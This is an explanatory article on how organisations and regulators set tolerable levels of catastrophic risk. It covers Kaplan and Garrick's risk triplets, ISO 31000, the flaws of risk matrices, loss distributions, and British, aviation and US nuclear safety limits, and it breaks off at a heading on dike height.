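# How organisations and governments decide what risk of catastrophe to accept

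## What are risk and risk tolerance?

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation or a society is prepared to bear. Airlines, chemical companies, nuclear regulators and laboratories all have to set one, openly or by default, because no safeguard eliminates the chance of an accident. They usually estimate how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do, then compare the result with a limit. For workplace injuries or warehouse fires, they can base the estimate on reliable data, because these events happen often enough to count. The method is harder to apply to an event that has never happened and could kill millions of people, or everyone, because there is no record to count from and most of the people who would die had no part in the decision.

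Risk analysts agree less on vocabulary than on method. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that authors define the word in their own way and explain their definition clearly.

### Hazard, likelihood and severity

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk also includes the chance that the harm occurs. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it but poses a great risk to a person in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The liner is a safeguard, and the paper expresses the relation loosely as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards. More safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero. Knowledge is also a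 safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger from it.

Likelihood is the probability of an event, or how often people expect it to happen per year. The difference matters for rare events. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, such as the number of turbine failures in a thousand years of operation, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. They defined this degree of confidence by imagining a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who is as sure of a claim as of drawing a number no higher than 632 gives that claim a probability of 0.632. In this sense, an event that has never happened can still have a probability. The probability is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, but Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same one.

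Severity is how much harm the event does if it happens, for instance in deaths or money. Multiplying the likelihood of each possible outcome by its severity, and adding up the products, gives the expected loss:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here p₁ is the likelihood of the first outcome and x₁ is its severity, and so on. A machine with a one-in-ten chance each year of a breakdown that costs €50,000 has an expected loss of €5,000 a year. Many engineers call this figure the risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* presents it as an often-used definition before turning to a more general one.

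### Risk as a set of triplets

The more general definition is Kaplan and Garrick's. They found "probability times consequence" misleading. Someone who asks about a risk, they argued, is asking what can happen, how likely that is, and how bad the consequences would be. One answer is a triplet (s, p, x), made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its severity. The risk is the complete set of such answers:

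R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Imagine a company that stores solvents and peroxides beside a small town. Its analysts list three accidents, with invented figures:

| Scenario | Likelihood per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Likelihood of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaking drum poisons a worker | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.01101 |
| Fire in the storage hall | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.00101 |
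| Explosion that reaches the houses | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

The expected loss is 0.017 deaths a year, or one death in about 59 years. Another store, where the only possible accident was an explosion that would kill 1,700 people, again with one chance in 100,000 a year, would have the same expected loss. A manager who sees only this figure cannot tell a workplace that loses a worker now and then from one that might destroy a town. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the product because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, and the two are "clearly not the same thing at all".

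Kaplan and Garrick preferred to show the whole spread of outcomes rather than only its average, the expected loss. The last column of the table gives points on what they called a risk curve, which shows, for each level of harm, the likelihood of harm at least that bad. The curves of the two stores cross because the first is more likely to kill somebody and the second is more likely to kill a thousand people, so neither store is riskier at every level of harm. An analyst can still rank the two risks by giving every outcome a weight and averaging the weights, but somebody has to choose those weights. Kaplan and Garrick allowed this method but warned that it loses a great deal of information.

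Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, complained that any list of scenarios is incomplete and that the accidents nobody had thought of were the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a category called "other" to the list. They argued that analysts can estimate its likelihood from the fact that nothing in it has happened in all the years of operation so far, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. This argument is more persuasive for turbines with long service records than for a technology with a short one, because a short record without accidents is weak evidence. The method also estimates only the likelihood of an unimagined accident, so analysts still have to guess how many people it would kill.

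Analysts are also often unsure how likely the accidents they have identified are. Kaplan and Garrick therefore replaced the single curve with a family of curves, so that an analyst can report, say, 90% confidence that accidents of a given size happen no more than once in 10,000 years. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) still cites their account and describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes.

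### The risk management cycle

After describing the risk, the company still has to decide what to do about its store. For such decisions, organisations of any size or sector can use *Risk management* (2018), a set of general guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The guidelines are known as ISO 31000, and ISO says they cannot be used for certification.

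The company begins by setting its criteria, the terms on which it will judge the risk. Suppose it decides that the store may cause no more than 0.01 expected deaths a year, and that the likelihood of an accident that kills 100 or more people may not exceed one in a million a year. ISO leaves such figures to each organisation. It asks the organisation to choose criteria that reflect its own values, objectives and resources, and to consider its obligations and the views of the people its decisions affect.

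Next the staff identify what could go wrong, which gives the three scenarios in the table. They then analyse how likely and how severe each one is and how well the existing controls work. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe. It advises combining several techniques.

Evaluation means comparing the results with the criteria. Many companies do this on a coloured grid of likelihood and severity, called a risk matrix. The store fails both criteria. Its expected loss of 0.017 deaths exceeds the limit of 0.01, and the explosion is ten times more likely than the limit for large accidents allows. The company could then ask for further analysis or reconsider whether it needs a store beside a town.

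The company decides to treat the risk. ISO's options include giving up the activity, removing the source of the risk, changing the likelihood or the consequences, sharing the risk through insurance or contracts, and retaining it by an informed decision. The company installs gas alarms, which cut the likelihood of a fatal leak to one in 500, and sprinklers, which cut the likelihood of a fatal fire to one in 5,000. It also keeps so little peroxide on the site that an explosion would kill ten people at most. The company accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures. It comes to 0.0031 expected deaths a year, and no accident on the list would kill 100 people.

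What the company had to do depended largely on the choice of criteria. If the only criterion had been the limit on expected deaths, the alarms and sprinklers would have been enough, since they bring the total down to 0.005, and the company could have left the risk of an explosion unchanged.

The cycle continues after acceptance. A smaller stock means more deliveries, so more tankers now drive through the town, and the staff have a new scenario to identify and analyse. ISO warns that treatment can create new risks and tells organisations to keep monitoring. *Risk Management* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2022), the Bureau's edition of ISO's official vocabulary, notes that residual risk can also include dangers nobody identified.

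### Appetite, tolerance, thresholds and criteria

That vocabulary distinguishes several terms that people often use interchangeably. Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. Risk tolerance, in ISO's narrower sense, is its readiness to bear the residual risk in order to achieve its objectives. Risk criteria are the standards for judging how significant a risk is. In the example, the company's willingness to trade in peroxides at all is part of its appetite, and its readiness to accept 0.0031 expected deaths a year is its tolerance.

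A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which the activity must stop or become safer. The company's two limits are thresholds. In American aviation, the threshold for failures that prevent safe flight and landing is a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) classifies thresholds as one type of risk acceptance criterion, meaning any condition under which an organisation finds a risk acceptable. Other acceptance criteria set no limit on risk. For example, an organisation may accept a risk because it uses the best available technology, or because the people in danger have consented.

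Organisations use these terms inconsistently. Koessler and colleagues found the same kind of limit called "risk limit", "tolerability limit" and "risk tolerance", the last of these in guidance on AI from NIST, the American standards institute. In company risk management it is also called "risk appetite". A reader who sees "risk tolerance" in a policy therefore has to check whether it means an attitude or a number. Usage of "tolerable" and "acceptable" also varies. Billarand (2022) points out that ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, treats them as synonyms, while ISO's vocabulary has the phrase "acceptable or tolerable" without explaining the difference.

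Kaplan and Garrick objected more fundamentally to the idea of acceptable risk. They wrote that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. A small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely, and a much larger one may be acceptable if its benefits are great enough. On this view, the company should compare whole options and choose the one with the best combination of costs, benefits and risks. A fixed threshold can still fit this argument if whoever sets it has already weighed the benefits, as in Koessler and colleagues' approach. In both cases, weighing benefits against risks is simplest when the same person receives the benefit and bears the risk.

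### Risk to the organisation and risk to others

At the chemical store, the company could lose stock, buildings, money and reputation, while the neighbours could lose their lives and receive little of the profit. Company risk management developed mainly to deal with the company's own kinds of loss. The standard ISO 31000 covers "risk faced by organizations" and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. ISO tells companies to consider their neighbours, but each company chooses its own objectives and can decide whether to include the neighbours' safety among them.

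Safety engineers instead define risk in terms of harm. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines *risk* (2013) as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, a definition taken from an earlier edition of Guide 51. The dictionary's entry *tolerable risk* (2013) refers to what people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Neither definition mentions an organisation's own objectives.

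Whether insurance counts as treating a risk depends on which definition is used. If the company insures the store, it has treated its risk in ISO 31000's sense, because part of the loss now falls on the insurer, but an explosion is just as likely to kill the neighbours. For this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves risk transfer out of its list of safety measures. It takes the stages of its process from ISO 31000 but relies on Guide 51 for the content of its analysis. A company can also lose only so much. An accident that kills 200 people and one that kills 20,000 may both bankrupt it, and the two would then look much alike in its accounts.

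ISO may change the standard. It closed comments on a committee draft of a third edition in March 2026, and its committee on risk management now lists a group for "Societal risk management".

### Two hazards with the same expected loss

For harm to other people, the simplest test of these ideas is a pair of imaginary hazards. Hazard A kills one person every year for certain. Hazard B has a one in eight billion chance each year of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Suppose that everyone knows both figures exactly. The expected losses are then:

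Hazard A: 1 × 1 death = 1 death a year

Hazard B: 1/8,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 deaths = 1 death a year

If hazard A kills at random, each person also has the same chance of dying from either hazard in a given year, one in eight billion. Over a century, however, hazard A kills 100 people, while hazard B almost certainly kills nobody, because the chance that it strikes at all is about one in 80 million. The chemical company's limits would not distinguish between the two hazards. Both far exceed the limit of 0.01 expected deaths a year, and both meet the limit for large accidents, hazard A because it never kills 100 people at once and hazard B because its likelihood is far below one in a million.

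Someone who counts every death the same and looks only at the average will judge hazards A and B equally bad. Someone else may find B worse because it would leave no survivors and no later generations. A third person may prefer B because under A somebody is sure to die this year. Kaplan and Garrick's triplets show that A and B are different risks, but not that one is worse than the other.

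## What goes wrong when likelihood is multiplied by severity?

Many organisations rank their risks by placing each one on a risk matrix and multiplying its row number by its column number, without calculating an expected loss. The score resembles likelihood multiplied by severity, but it can put risks in a different order, and it is least reliable for rare catastrophes. Multiplying the exact likelihood by the exact severity avoids these errors but still leaves out much of what makes a catastrophe bad.

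### How a risk matrix works

To build a matrix, a company divides likelihood and severity into numbered bands, most often five of each. Its staff then place every risk in a cell, multiply the two numbers and deal with the highest-scoring risks first. The grid below comes from ELFT's *Risk Grading Matrix* (2022), which an NHS trust in London uses. The CAA's *General Aviation Policy Framework Appendix B* has the same scores for safety risks in British aviation.

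| Severity | Rare (1): once in 100 years | Unlikely (2): once in 10 years | Possible (3): once a year | Likely (4): once a month | Almost certain (5): once in 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Major (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Moderate (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Minor (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Negligible (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

RDaSH's *Risk Matrix* (2023), from a trust in northern England, grades scores of 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as moderate, 8 to 12 as high and 15 to 25 as extreme. A rare catastrophe scores 5, so it counts as moderate.

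The numbers from 1 to 5 are ranks, which put the bands in order without showing how far apart they are. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplying ranks has no more defined meaning than multiplying the words "high" and "moderate". On ELFT's scale, the likelihood number rises fivefold from "rare" to "almost certain", while the frequency rises about 9,000-fold. A catastrophe once in ten years scores 2 × 5 = 10, and a minor harm every four days scores 5 × 2 = 10. One catastrophe in a decade therefore gets the same score as about 900 minor harms, although nobody has judged them equally bad. ELFT warns below its table that the scores are not a precise mathematical measure.

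Because ranks express only order, a company could just as well number the bands downwards, with 1 for the worst. Five of the 30 oil and gas industry papers reviewed by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel did this, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*. The choice can reverse a ranking. On five-point scales numbered upwards, a rare catastrophe (likelihood 1, severity 5) scores 5 and an unlikely moderate harm (likelihood 2, severity 3) scores 6, so the moderate harm ranks first. When the scales are numbered downwards, the catastrophe scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the moderate harm scores 4 × 3 = 12. Lower scores now mean greater risk, so the catastrophe ranks first.

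Multiplying ranks also scores rare catastrophes lower than more likely, less severe harms with the same expected loss. Suppose that each band stands for ten times the likelihood or severity of the band below it. A rare catastrophe (likelihood 1, severity 5), an unlikely major harm (2 and 4) and a possible moderate harm (3 and 3) then have the same expected loss, but they score 5, 8 and 9. On RDaSH's grades, the catastrophe is a moderate risk and the other two are high. Ranks on such a scale work like logarithms, so an organisation should add them, which gives 6 in all three cases. The International Maritime Organization adds them in its matrix, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces.

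### Cox's consistency conditions

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined how closely any matrix can match the true product of likelihood and severity. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his three conditions for a matrix whose cells are red for the highest risks, green for the lowest and yellow in between. Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. Betweenness requires that a slight increase in both likelihood and severity cannot move a risk straight from green to red. Consistent colouring requires equal risks to have the same colour. No grid can fully meet this last condition, because lines of equal risk curve through cells with straight borders, so Cox required it only for red and green.

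These conditions rule out most colourings. A red cell cannot share a border with a green one, because risk varies along the border, so some risks on the green side would be larger than some on the red side. No cell in the lowest row of likelihood can be red either. That row reaches down to zero likelihood, so every cell in it contains risks close to zero, which are smaller than some of the risks in the green corner cell. Together, the three conditions require the whole lowest row of likelihood and the whole lowest column of severity to be green. Only one colouring of a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three colours meets all three conditions.

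This result is awkward for anyone worried about catastrophes, because a consistent matrix must colour the rarest band green even where severity is greatest. A manager who colours that cell red to draw attention to it violates weak consistency. The manager may still be right to do so, but has to justify it on grounds other than expected loss.

Typical matrices also distinguish poorly between risks. Cox found that if someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix may show clearly and correctly which is larger in fewer than one case in ten. One cause is range compression, in which very different risks receive the same rating. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that if each likelihood and severity band covers a factor of ten, risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

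### When the smaller risk ranks higher

An example of Cox's, which Krisper retells, compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, an American military safety standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency band. The first leak is rated a medium risk because an ounce of fuel is a negligible harm, and the second is rated a high risk because ten pounds is a marginal or critical harm. But the first leak happens 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 times a week, so it loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second. The top frequency band has no upper limit, so both leaks get the same frequency rating even though the first happens 840 times as often.

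Such errors can become the rule when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse harms happen less often. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, give the relation that Cox used to prove this:

frequency = z − severity

Let z be 0.75, and let the likelihood and severity scales both run from 0 to 1 with a single border at 0.5. A hazard is low if both its scores are below the border and medium if one is above it.

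| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and frequent | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| In the middle | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| Severe and infrequent | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

With these figures, every medium hazard has a product below 0.125 and every low hazard has a product above it. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a low and a medium hazard would be wrong every time, and would do better by tossing a coin.

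Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation to be common, because safety work concentrates on serious harms and makes them rarer. The three accidents at the chemical store show the same pattern. To see whether the problem occurs in practice, the researchers used Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, although the low category covered a thousandfold range. Risks appeared in the wrong order only after the researchers added hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Cox's worst case is therefore mathematically sound, but this test is weak evidence of how often it happens, because it covered only 12 hazards and the researchers assigned the severities themselves.

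### The corner with the rarest and worst events

Range compression is most extreme in the corner cell that holds the least likely and most severe events. The *Risk Scoring Guide* (2018) from ULH, a hospital trust in Lincolnshire, defines its lowest likelihood band as less than one chance in 1,000, with no lower limit. An event with a chance of one in 2,000 therefore shares a band with one that has a chance of one in a billion. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports that the lowest band of the UK's National Risk Register covers everything below one in 500.

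The top severity band usually has no upper limit. *What's in a number?* (Wolters Kluwer, 2018) observes that an example table from the International Civil Aviation Organization puts an accident with one or two deaths in the same band as one with mass casualties. In a financial example from JPT, the top band starts at $20 million and also covers a loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil spill cost BP.

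One cell of a risk grid might cover all accidents that have a likelihood below one in 1,000 and kill at least 100 people. A one-in-a-billion chance of 100 deaths belongs there, with an expected loss of 0.0000001 deaths. So does a chance of just under one in 1,000 that all eight billion people die, with an expected loss of nearly eight million deaths. The second risk is about 80 trillion times as large as the first, but both get the same score. On the NHS grid they would score 5, as would a negligible harm that happens every four days.

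A company could add more bands. About ten on each scale, each covering a factor of ten, would stretch from a single death to eight billion and from near certainty to one in a billion. But staff would then have to estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened to within a factor of ten. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, cites research in which people treated probabilities of up to about 5% as zero. The Ministry of Defence warns that staff who know the grid may choose estimates that keep a risk away from senior managers. They can also split one accident into several, each less likely than the whole, and the matrix would not reveal this because it doesn't add risks together.

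### What an exact product leaves out

If a company knows every likelihood and severity exactly and multiplies the real figures, the ranking errors disappear. Krisper notes that this product passes a set of tests for risk measures that Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999, such as the requirement that the measure double when the risk doubles. None of these tests requires a measure to reflect the spread of outcomes, so Kaplan and Garrick's objection to the product still applies.

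Adding up the products for separate risks also hides whether those risks are connected. Consider a company with 100 warehouses, each with a one-in-100 chance of burning down in a given year. Each fire would cost €1 million, so the expected loss is €1 million a year. If the fires are independent, the chance of losing six or more warehouses in one year is below one in 1,000. If all the warehouses depend on the same faulty sprinkler valve and stand in the path of the same wildfire, there might be a one-in-100 chance that they all burn together. The expected loss is still €1 million a year, but the company now has to be able to survive a loss of €100 million.

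Whether a firm can survive a loss depends on its capital, which is left out when likelihood is multiplied by severity. A firm with €10 million might face a one-in-ten chance each year of losing €1 million, or a one-in-100 chance of losing all €10 million. Both have an expected loss of €100,000 a year. The firm can pay for the smaller loss out of later profits, even if it happens several times, but the larger loss would put it out of business. If the one-in-100 risk stays the same every year, the firm has about a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times).

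Ruin in this sense depends on who bears the loss. A fire that ruins a warehouse owner may be an ordinary claim for an insurer, and an economy can recover from an insurer's failure. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay for the loss or rebuild.

A loss can also be irreversible without ruining anyone, as when a mine destroys the only habitat of a rare plant. If the damage proves worse than expected, the mine's owner cannot undo it, whereas a company that pollutes a river can stop and clean it up. If analysts give both projects the same expected loss on today's evidence, the figure omits the value of being able to correct a mistake later.

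Analysts could still multiply likelihood by severity if they included all this in severity, counting bankruptcy or extinction as worse than the money or lives lost alone. But somebody would have to choose the extra weight. For this reason, Wall argues that Kaplan and Garrick's triplets need a fourth element, a measure of how the decision maker feels about each outcome.

### The case for matrices

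Users of risk matrices often claim much less for them than critics assume. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, the risk consultant Talbot (2017) values the discussion a matrix provokes more than the rating. In his example, staff rate an injury from a leaking kitchen pipe as unlikely, then check the records and find more than seven such incidents in ten years. They raise the rating, and though the risk remains low, calling a plumber costs so little that they should do it anyway. Talbot concludes that a matrix should support decisions without making them, and that most of Cox's objections apply only when people use it alone. He cares little whether a risk ranks third or fourth, as long as it receives attention.

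That argument works for risks that reach the list, but a rare catastrophe with a score of 5 may not. Cox's case of negative correlation shows that even a rough sorting into serious and minor risks can fail. The Ministry of Defence recommends matrices for a first, coarse sift and says they should not be the only technique used for complex or high-consequence issues. An organisation can follow this advice by sending everything in the top severity band for detailed analysis, whatever its likelihood score.

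According to JPT, Thomas and his co-authors found no published scientific study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people understand matrices in two online experiments with a total of 2,699 participants. The matrices were not always better than a short text. People understood them better when the labels rose in the same way as the underlying quantities, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

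### Loss distributions, exceedance curves and the worst cases

The main alternative is to estimate the whole distribution of losses. Wall illustrates this with earthquake damage over 20 years. Geologists supply the expected number and strength of earthquakes, engineers and insurers relate strength to damage, and a computer simulates many possible 20-year periods to produce a graph of how often each total cost occurs. Wall then applies a formula for the decision maker's attitude to losses and concludes that doing nothing carries a significant risk. If the decision maker regarded a somewhat higher cost as normal, the same graph would lead to the opposite conclusion. The decision therefore depends on the decision maker's attitude as well as the distribution, and the estimates of the most extreme losses are only as reliable as the model of the largest earthquakes.

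Analysts can draw such a distribution as a risk curve like Kaplan and Garrick's, also called an exceedance curve, which shows the probability of losses of at least a given size. Using "at least" avoids a fault that Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, found in weather warnings. Suppose forecasters issue a warning when any severity band has a probability of 10% or more. They would issue one for an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, but not for a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is then 27%. Taggart and Wilke propose defining the bands as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme".

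A company can compare its exceedance curve with a limit for each size of loss, but this does not determine which of two options to choose if their curves cross. A curve of yearly deaths also shows extinction only as the largest number of deaths and does not show that recovery would be impossible.

Conditional value at risk reduces the bad end of the distribution to one figure. It is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Recall the chemical store and the second store, whose only possible accident would kill 1,700 people with a chance of one in 100,000 a year. For the worst thousandth of years, the second store's figure is (0.00001 × 1,700) ÷ 0.001 = 17 deaths. The same calculation for both stores gives:

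| Measure | Chemical store | Second store |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1 in 1,000 years | 6.95 | 17 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1 in 100,000 years | 200 | 1,700 |

The measure gives different figures for two stores with the same expected loss, but the size of the gap depends on the fraction the analyst chooses. Like expected loss, it is an average, so it doesn't show the spread among the worst cases. A third store with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 17 people would also have a figure of 17 in the middle row. The result also depends heavily on the likelihood of the rarest event. If the true chance of the explosion at the second store is one in 10,000 a year, the 17 becomes 170.

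## How do regulators decide how much risk is tolerable?

An exceedance curve shows how often accidents of a given size or larger happen, but someone still has to decide what frequency is tolerable. Regulators of factories, aircraft, reactors and dikes have published limits. Some started from risks that people already lived with, and others from the cost of protection. Their limits are hard to compare because they use different measures of risk.

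### The British three-band scheme

In 1986, after a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. Until then, experts had mostly decided such questions. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), written for the general public on the principle that the people who bear a risk should share in the final judgment about it.

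HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it, which means being prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it to gain some benefit, and expect someone to keep it under control and reduce it further where possible.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general. It has three bands:

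| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | The operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

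The figures are limits on individual risk, the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person. HSE normally calculates this risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard.

The limits resemble risks that people in Britain already faced. In its nuclear document, HSE put the yearly risk of death at about one in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, and the risk from a gas fire or explosion at home at one in a million. Traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year, roughly one person in 10,000. HSE also wrote that the upper limits reflected international agreements and suited the activities that are hardest to control.

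Most British industries do much better than the upper limits require. In 1999/2000, one construction worker in about 21,000 died at work, and one service worker in about 389,000. HSE can still act on a risk in the lowest band. Domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, but some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk. HSE responded by enforcing the rules more firmly. It describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) points out that they have no force of law.

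### As low as reasonably practicable

The legal duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". British courts had interpreted similar words in Edwards v National Coal Board in 1949. An employer must weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether an operator can afford a measure, and holds large and small operators to the same standard.

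HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, applied this test to sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It used a ratio:

proportion factor = cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm it prevents

Suppose a chemical plant could buy a shut-off system for £600,000 that would prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in all. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the undiscounted benefit is £330,000 and the factor, cost divided by benefit, is about 1.8. If the plant's risk is only just above the broadly acceptable band, the company can probably refuse, because a factor slightly above 1 may already count as grossly disproportionate there. Near the unacceptable band, the guidance mentions a suggested maximum factor of 10, and the company would then have to buy the system even for £3.3 million. HSE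 admitted that it was unclear how the factor should rise between these two points.

The number of possible victims also matters. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes its solicitor's guidance that judgments of gross disproportion should reflect the chance of large numbers of people "being killed in one go".

Most employers never need this calculation, because HSE first expects them to follow established good practice, whatever the estimated risk. For example, a machine needs a guard even if someone uses it for only a minute. For new or poorly studied hazards, there may be no good practice to follow, so the decision depends more on the risk estimate, even though estimates are least reliable for these hazards.

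The gross disproportion test is now disputed. According to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a court in Quantum v Baker called it "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute. A government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing the test with one based on what is proportionate to the risk. The taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* also proposed that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk.

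In its response to the UK Parliament, the government promised an independent panel on how the nuclear sector interprets the scheme. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the panel's deadline is June 2026 and the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) reports that ONR intends to use the panel's findings in its revised assessment principles, which it expects to publish in December 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

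### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation regulators derived their limit from past accidents. When they worked it out, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, which left one accident in ten million flight-hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that would each be catastrophic, and shared the total equally among them:

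1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

European and American guidance on aircraft certification still sets the limit for the probability of a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration revised its system safety rule in 2024 and kept the requirement that such a failure be "extremely improbable", which its guidance equates with that figure. The rule also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

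The limit depends on the assumed number of possible catastrophic failures, which the European guidance describes as arbitrary. An aircraft with 1,000 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would crash ten times as often as the regulators intended. The number of crashes also grows with traffic. If every aircraft only just met the target, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have five crashes a year from system failures.

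This method needs an accident record that people are willing to live with, which a new industry does not have.

### The American goals for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defined tolerable risk from reactors as a fraction of the risks people already face. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living within a mile of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At the American death rates of the time, this meant an annual risk of about five in ten million for prompt death and two in a million for fatal cancer.

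Engineers cannot easily check a reactor design against these goals, because the number of deaths depends on the wind, the evacuation and where people live. The NRC therefore also uses a subsidiary limit on damage to the reactor core. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give it as one in 10,000 per reactor-year, compared with one in 100,000 in France. With invented figures for the later steps, the link to the first goal looks like this. If one core-damage accident in ten led to a large early release of radioactivity, and such a release killed one in 20 of the nearest neighbours, each neighbour's risk would be:

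1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000 per year

This equals the goal of five in ten million. With weaker containment or slower evacuation, the same core-damage limit would not be strict enough to meet it.

Both goals protect the average individual and put no limit on total deaths. A reactor near a large city and one in a desert could meet them equally well, even though an accident near the city could kill far more people. The core-damage limit also applies to each reactor separately, so 100 reactors estimated to be exactly at the limit would average one core-damage accident a century if the estimates were accurate.

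The NRC is now revising a related rule on radiation doses, which is separate from its limit on core damage. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to stop requiring doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP, and to use a graded approach instead. The NRC considered using only fixed "go/no-go" limits but rejected this because the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is certainly safe.

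### The cheapest height for a dike

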